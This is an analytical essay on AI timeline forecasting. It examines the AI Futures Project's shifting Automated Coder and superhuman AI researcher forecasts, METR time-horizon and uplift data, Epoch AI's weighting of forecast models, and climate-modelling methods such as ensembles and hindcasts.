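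The people who graded AI 2027 also wrote it, so they have an interest in the result. Naam, a critic, reached a much less favourable conclusion by comparing the scenario with figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the time horizons in the original scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. Both sides can be right about their own measure, because companies' internal tasks are messier than METR's. But AI 2027 describes AI taking over research inside companies, so Naam's comparison is closer to its subject.

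Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 would not test the scenario's most important claim, that AI research then speeds up dramatically and leads to superintelligence within about a year. A forecaster who expected no such speed-up could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025.

### How the forecasters' medians moved in a year

In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. Early in 2026, his median for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032, and by April 2026 it was mid-2030. After a year of new models and corrections, his forecast was almost the same as his original one, but for different reasons.

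Most of the move to later dates came from changes to the model. The developers wrote in December 2025 that rebuilding it had changed their forecast more than all the evidence since April. In August 2026, Lifland recalled that the AI 2027 model had given December 2028, and that he had chosen 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks his own judgement looks more accurate than the model's date.

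The move back to earlier dates came mainly from data. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift about as large as Lifland's. They gave four main reasons:

- METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements.
- METR had tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
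- Their estimates of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

They did not publish how much each reason contributed, but a simplified calculation gives a rough estimate. Suppose that the 80% time horizon in early 2026 was 2.4 hours, a fifth of the 12 hours METR reported at 50%, and that it grows at a constant rate. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, requires 11.3 doublings, which take 62 months at 5.5 months each and 45 months at four months each. Lowering the requirement to one working year shortens this to 39 months. The faster doubling time therefore accounts for 17 of the 23 months, or about three-quarters. The real model's doublings get easier over time, so these total times are too long,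 but the split is plausible. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount, and the update mentions no change to his requirement.

The faster doubling time came partly from METR's revised tasks and partly from the forecasters' reanalysis of old results, so even the data-driven part of the forecast change did not entirely reflect AI progress. A new measurement method can move a forecast by many months even when no model has become more capable.

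In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts again in November, after inferring a speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, that speed-up had less than a 4% chance of occurring.

### What so small a record can show

Cotra's January forecast looks excellent partly because of luck. Her interval of 15 to 40 hours corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, and her median missed by only 0.17 doublings. If her interval was the right width, she had about a one-in-six chance of getting that close. A time horizon of 16 or 38 hours would have been just as consistent with a well-judged forecast, but the forecast would have looked far less impressive.

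One result is also weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated or overconfident. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% intervals contain the answer 60% of the time, and an overconfident forecaster's contain it only 30% of the time. A single hit is then twice as likely if the forecaster is well calibrated, and five independent hits are 32 times as likely. But the AI forecasts for 2026 are not independent, because Cotra, the METR staff and the AI Futures Project all looked at the same chart. If METR's tasks had been misleading, all three would probably have missed.

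The forecasts also addressed very different questions. Cotra predicted one score less than a year ahead from an existing trend, whereas in her 2020 report she tried to predict an event 30 years away for which no score existed. The report's algorithm input had a large error, but extrapolating 2020 benchmarks could not have given a date for transformative AI. Comparing the two forecasts mostly shows that near events are easier to predict than distant ones.

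A fairer comparison would test both methods on the same question over the same period, as Fildes and Kourentzes did for temperature and Way and colleagues did for solar power. The closest equivalent in AI uses forecasts of the 80% time horizon. A central run of the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model was within 4% of the actual pace by early 2026, but a simple trend line with METR's faster doubling time of about four months would also have done well. The two methods gave such similar answers over that period that the outcome could hardly show which was better.

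The two kinds of forecast should differ more once growth in compute slows or AI speeds up research much further. Until then, forecasters can learn more from checking a structural model's inputs, as Crox did, than from counting how many forecasts came true. They can compare growth in spending, the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms with a forecast within a year or two, long before they know whether its final date was right. A trend forecast can't be checked this way because it predicts only the score.

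## What AI forecasting would need to use ensembles and constraints

AI forecasters have begun to compare many models and to tie long-range forecasts to present-day observations, as climate scientists do, though mostly by judgement.

### Five models and eight opinions

Epoch AI reviewed the main forecasts of transformative AI, most of them in their late 2022 versions. Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to add up to one and averaged them across people.

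| Model | How it arrives at a date | Chance by 2050 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compares the compute that biology suggests is needed with the compute developers can afford | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts | 11% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Looks at how often the economy has moved to a much better way of producing things | 8% | 0.16 |
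| Insights | Estimates what share of the necessary discoveries people have already made | 8% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Estimates when people could scan and simulate a human brain | 25% | 0.03 |

Semi-informative priors build on Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of success after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). Counting every year of AI research from 1956 to 2020 as a failure gives 1/67, or 1.5%, for the next year. Laplace's rule starts by assuming a 50% chance in the first year, which is far too high for 1956, so Davidson, who built the model, replaced that assumption.

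Epoch AI treated each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions hold, and took the weighted average of the forecasts. This gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. The same calculation with the table's rounded figures gives 29%. The difference is probably because Epoch AI fitted smooth curves to the forecasts before averaging them.

The weights matter a great deal. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. The chance by 2050 is 41% with only the first person's weights and 16% with only the second's. At least for 2050, the weights seem to matter more than the method of combining forecasts, although Epoch AI warned of the opposite. Averaging the odds geometrically, as Epoch AI did for a separate set of expert forecasts, lowers the chance only from 29% to 24%.

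Knutti and colleagues' formula for weighting climate models has one term for accuracy and another for duplication. Epoch AI's weights did not formally account for either. A reader of the Epoch review on LessWrong pointed out that Karnofsky and Cotra influence each other through conversation, and that forecasters on Metaculus and in the forecasting team Samotsvety already take biological anchors into account. The reader saw a "severe echo chamber effect" and so gave more weight to semi-informative priors.

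Weights also can't correct for models that are all biased in the same direction. The earliest median among the five models was 2052, so no choice of weights could have produced an earlier one. The 2052 median came from the biological anchors model, whose estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress has since proved far too low.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) presents a newer, single-team mixture that combines three ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The team's AI Futures Model then calculates when a company will have that much.

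The original method uses METR's time horizon. The team considers it serviceable but sees two large weaknesses: nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and people disagree strongly about whether each doubling gets easier. Errors in measuring the time horizon matter less. Even the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling.

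Another method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The authors extend this relation and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Todd favours revenue because it is the hardest measure to game, since customers who pay more are probably getting something more useful. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers, and the model includes neither.

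The team gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the gain, uplift minus 1, and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

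time = 5 months × log₂(19/1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
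| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

The method's main advantage over time horizons is that the target matters little. Even a target of 100 would add only a year. But the other two inputs are hard to measure. METR's trial found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers an underestimate, while Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4.

The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey came after the arrival of Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model. The team corrected for this by using the date when Anthropic's long-run trend would have reached the model's ECI score, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland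 and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

Because this estimate subtracts 1 from the uplift to get the gain, even a constant bias in the surveys can change the doubling time a lot. If staff overstated their speed by 20% in both surveys, the true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and the gain grew 56-fold instead of 12-fold. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

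A survey by METR (2026) suggests slower growth. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The gain above 1 doubled about every seven months over the first year, but their forecast implies that the next doubling would take 20 months. At seven months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive around the beginning of 2029. This comparison is loose because respondents estimated the value of their work, while Kokotajlo's method requires the speed of coding at leading AI companies.

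### Whether agreement between the methods counts as support

The three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the team. They took the agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied.

However, the methods have a lot in common. They use the same model and the same projections of compute and staff. The same three people chose the inputs, using data on a few companies' AI models. Lifland also looked at results from the simple uplift calculation before settling on his estimates for it.

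If three methods each have a typical error of 12 months, and the errors of any two have a correlation *ρ*, the typical error of the average is

12 × √((1 + 2*ρ*)/3) months

The error of the averaged forecast is 6.9 months if the methods' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 11.2 months, barely better than one method alone. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasting methods, but it is probably high.

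The forecasts by Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland differed from one another much more than the results of Kokotajlo's three methods did. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and his 90th percentile was 2030. Halstead's were January 2029 and 2050, and Lifland's were January 2030 and 2070. One person's three guesses may agree mainly because they reflect one outlook on AI.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the same argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They treat the shift towards earlier dates in expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. But people who bet on prediction markets read the compute models, and the bettors, modellers and surveyed experts all see the same new AI systems.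 The agreement between the methods is good evidence that AI has progressed faster than people expected, but weaker evidence for any particular date.

### From present acceleration to a date in 2027

In November 2026 the team used a method much like an emergent constraint. They wanted to date the superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Their inference had four steps:

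1. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.
2. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8 = 1.74.)
3. They kept only the simulations from the AI Futures Model in which AI had this effect in November 2026.
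4. They read off when those simulations reached a superhuman AI researcher.

The median was February 2027. They also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
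| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, gave only a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. By November every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

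A mechanism supports the inference. If AI speeds up research, better AI speeds it up more, so a strong effect today should mean an earlier date. The team also built this relation into the model before METR published its estimate, so they did not find it by searching for correlations.

The observation is much less secure. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Tadepalli had put AI's share at about 44%. The same logarithmic calculation gives:

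| Total acceleration | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (including other companies' models) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 (would not have surprised METR) | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Only one of these six combinations gives the 1.7 that the team used as its filter, and four of the other five are lower.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's ECI scores may instead have risen faster because the company was catching up with OpenAI. The scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If this happened only because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later, it is no reason to expect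 a further speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI could have made researchers as productive as the inference seems to require. In the model he uses, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, a company without it would need 7² = 49 times as many researchers to keep up, because extra staff partly duplicate each other's work. If that were true, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, which he finds hard to believe.

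OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10–12%. This is far below sevenfold, though it probably understates AI's total effect, since GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, and Anthropic may use AI differently.

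Additional data also changed the dates, which became later when Lifland and colleagues required the simulations to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. A proper test would apply the same filter to other companies, or to an earlier acceleration whose consequences are now known. Google DeepMind is a difficult case for the theory. Tadepalli points out that its new Gemini models had largely closed the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, although its research automation looked less advanced than what METR described at Anthropic.

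The constraint does worst on diversity, because the filtered simulations are thousands of runs of one model with different settings. In climate science, Sanderson and colleagues found a relation that held within such an ensemble but failed in models from other groups. Relying on the February 2027 date would be premature until the relation between present acceleration and arrival date appears in models with different equations, such as Kwa's smaller one.

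The team's August model also gave the observation less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Filtering keeps those rare runs, which assumes that the equations are right. For illustration, a forecaster might start out 80% sure of the equations and think METR's result would be 30% likely if the model had missed something important. The weights are then 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the equations being right and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the model having missed something, so confidence in the equations falls to about 35%. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong and looked for the reason, but reached no firm conclusion.

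METR's result is good reason to give earlier dates more weight, but the filter makes that evidence look much more precise than it is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction, but some people overreacted and many should have moved months earlier. That seems a sensible response to one report with most of its key evidence redacted.

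### The same experiment in every model

The AI equivalent of quadrupling carbon dioxide would be a large, artificial change that every modelling group makes to its model. One candidate is to make every researcher work three times as fast overnight while holding compute fixed. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve only through experiment compute, so the pace of progress would not change. Under Tadepalli's formula, progress would speed up by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. In a model where only labour matters, it would speed up by a factor of three.

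All of these models could fit the past equally well and still differ threefold on what happens when AI supplies the labour. Other useful experiments would stop compute growth on a set date, turn off AI's help with research, or automate all coding at once. Every group would report the same monthly outputs, such as the time horizon, coding uplift and algorithmic efficiency.

Kwa (2026) tried something like this on a small scale. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa used that figure in several standard economic models to calculate the gain in researchers' productivity, and all of them gave more than a twofold gain. But every model assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and others at METR disagreed with the modelling and the conclusion. The choice among these models therefore matters less than the assumption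 they share.

### Shared scenarios for compute and policy

Forecasters often can't tell whether two forecast dates differ because of the models or because of assumptions about the world. This happened even within the AI Futures Project, whose documentation implied that the authors adjusted their forecasts for political and other non-technical delays, although some of them were assuming there would be none. In August they agreed to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible.

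A common set might start with three scenarios: compute keeps growing at its recent pace, compute growth halves from 2028, and governments cap the largest training runs from mid-2027. Each would need regularly updated yearly figures for training compute, experiment compute and research staff. Halstead noted in August that his team's input data dated from the previous December and that he now expected more investment.

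Such scenarios would also be useful outside the field. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular decision would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how different investment or diplomatic choices would change a timeline. They also recommend that governments, like defence planners, prepare for plausible and serious scenarios without waiting for experts to agree on probabilities.

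### Forecasting the past with a frozen model

A hindcast starts a model at a past date, using only what people knew then, and compares the results with what happened. For AI, a group could start its model at the end of 2023, but supply the actual compute and staffing figures for 2024 to 2026, and compare the time horizons it produces with the measured ones. Using the actual figures would distinguish errors in the model from wrong guesses about spending, as Hausfather's test did for climate.

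But modellers already know how those years went and can hardly avoid choosing settings that reproduce them. They could reduce this problem by depositing a dated, read-only copy of the code and settings and rerunning it each year with updated inputs. Lifland and Kokotajlo do something similar when they grade AI 2027, but a scenario has no inputs to correct, so they can't tell from the grades which part of the reasoning failed.

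METR's report has already given the August 2026 model one rough hindcast of this kind, but the result depends on how accurately AI's effect was measured. The model failed if METR is right, though it may have done much better if the true effect is closer to 1.3 than 1.7.

### Predictions on which the models disagree

A near-term result helps choose between models only if they give it different probabilities. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, which test results would change their forecasts. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, their median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress would be about 20%. If AI beat people at day-long research tasks, their forecasts would change little, because many already expected this by 2027.

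Future scores could help distinguish the two explanations of Anthropic's speed-up. If Anthropic was catching up after adopting reasoning training late, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If the cause is feedback, with AI speeding up AI research, the rate should keep increasing. Suppose the chance that Anthropic is progressing at three times its old pace by late 2027 is 60% under the feedback explanation and 15% under the catch-up explanation. Observing a threefold pace would then multiply the odds in favour of feedback by four, and observing a slower pace would roughly halve them.

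Forecasters would have to publish these probabilities before the outcome is known. Sarma and colleagues suggest events that should prompt a rethink of long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Each modelling group could give a probability that each of these two events will happen by a specific date.

### Measuring how research responds

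The most important missing numbers are how much extra research effort speeds up progress, how well more labour can make up for scarce compute, and how quickly good ideas run out. Forecasters now estimate these from a short history in which all the inputs grew together. A company could learn more by varying one input at a time. For example, it could double the experiment compute of randomly chosen teams for three months, then have judges score all the teams' results without knowing which teams got the extra compute.

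Experiments on AI's own contribution are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its newest trial of coding speed had become unreliable because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it is. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task took.

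Asking researchers what they would give up to keep their AI avoids some of these problems, and companies could repeat OpenAI's question every quarter. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies develop standard ways to measure how much of their research AI has automated. They expect companies to be reluctant, since none wants to be the only one revealing this, and suggest voluntary agreements or government help with sharing.

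Forecasters are already using a few new measurements in their models. In August, Lifland raised two of his research-taste settings because of an unpublished evaluation by a new organisation, P-Zero Research. In the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. Once the evaluation is public, other groups will be able to check whether it justifies the change.

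### Teams that don't borrow from each other

Using twenty versions of the AI Futures Model would be little more useful than using one. Sarma and colleagues want scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling, with outsiders challenging the central assumptions and publishing how much each one changes the result. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies they forecast, and that universities, civil society and governments all take part. They also want to involve econometricians, historians of technology and others from outside the field.

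Their own review shows how hard independence is to achieve. They thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback, and AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first drafts. For stricter independence, several teams could build models from the same published data without seeing each other's equations, and submit their results on the same day. Models from four or five such teams would probably be more informative than dozens of variants from people who read the same blogs.

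### If every model leaves out the same thing

All of these improvements could still produce a set of models that agree with each other and are wrong. Suppose that AI speeds up most research work by a factor *s*, but that a share *q* of the work can't go any faster. The overall speed-up, by a rule known as Amdahl's law, is

1/(*q* + (1 − *q*)/*s*)

If *s* = 20 and all of the work speeds up, research goes 20 times as fast. If 10% of the work can't speed up, research goes 6.9 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI would make it only 10 times as fast. Models that all omitted *q* would agree on 20, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

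Sceptics have suggested several possible omissions of this kind. Tadepalli accepts that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but says it isn't evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step might need slow data collection in the outside world. Naam thinks forecasts based on tidy benchmark tasks leave out the difficulty of real work, and Lorica makes the same point more mildly about METR's assessment.

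Once somebody names a candidate, modellers can add it to their models. One group could add slow data collection, another could add untidy work, and a third could leave out both. The spread of their forecasts would show how much each one matters. Companies could then measure *q* directly by recording how long projects wait for things that AI can't speed up. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead already makes a crude allowance for sequential steps the model may have missed, by setting a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts.

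Omissions that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, because AI forecasters have nothing like the ice ages, which climate scientists can use to check their models. Lifland makes some allowance for these omissions by setting his dates later than his model's, but how much later is a guess, and more models of the same kind would not improve that guess.
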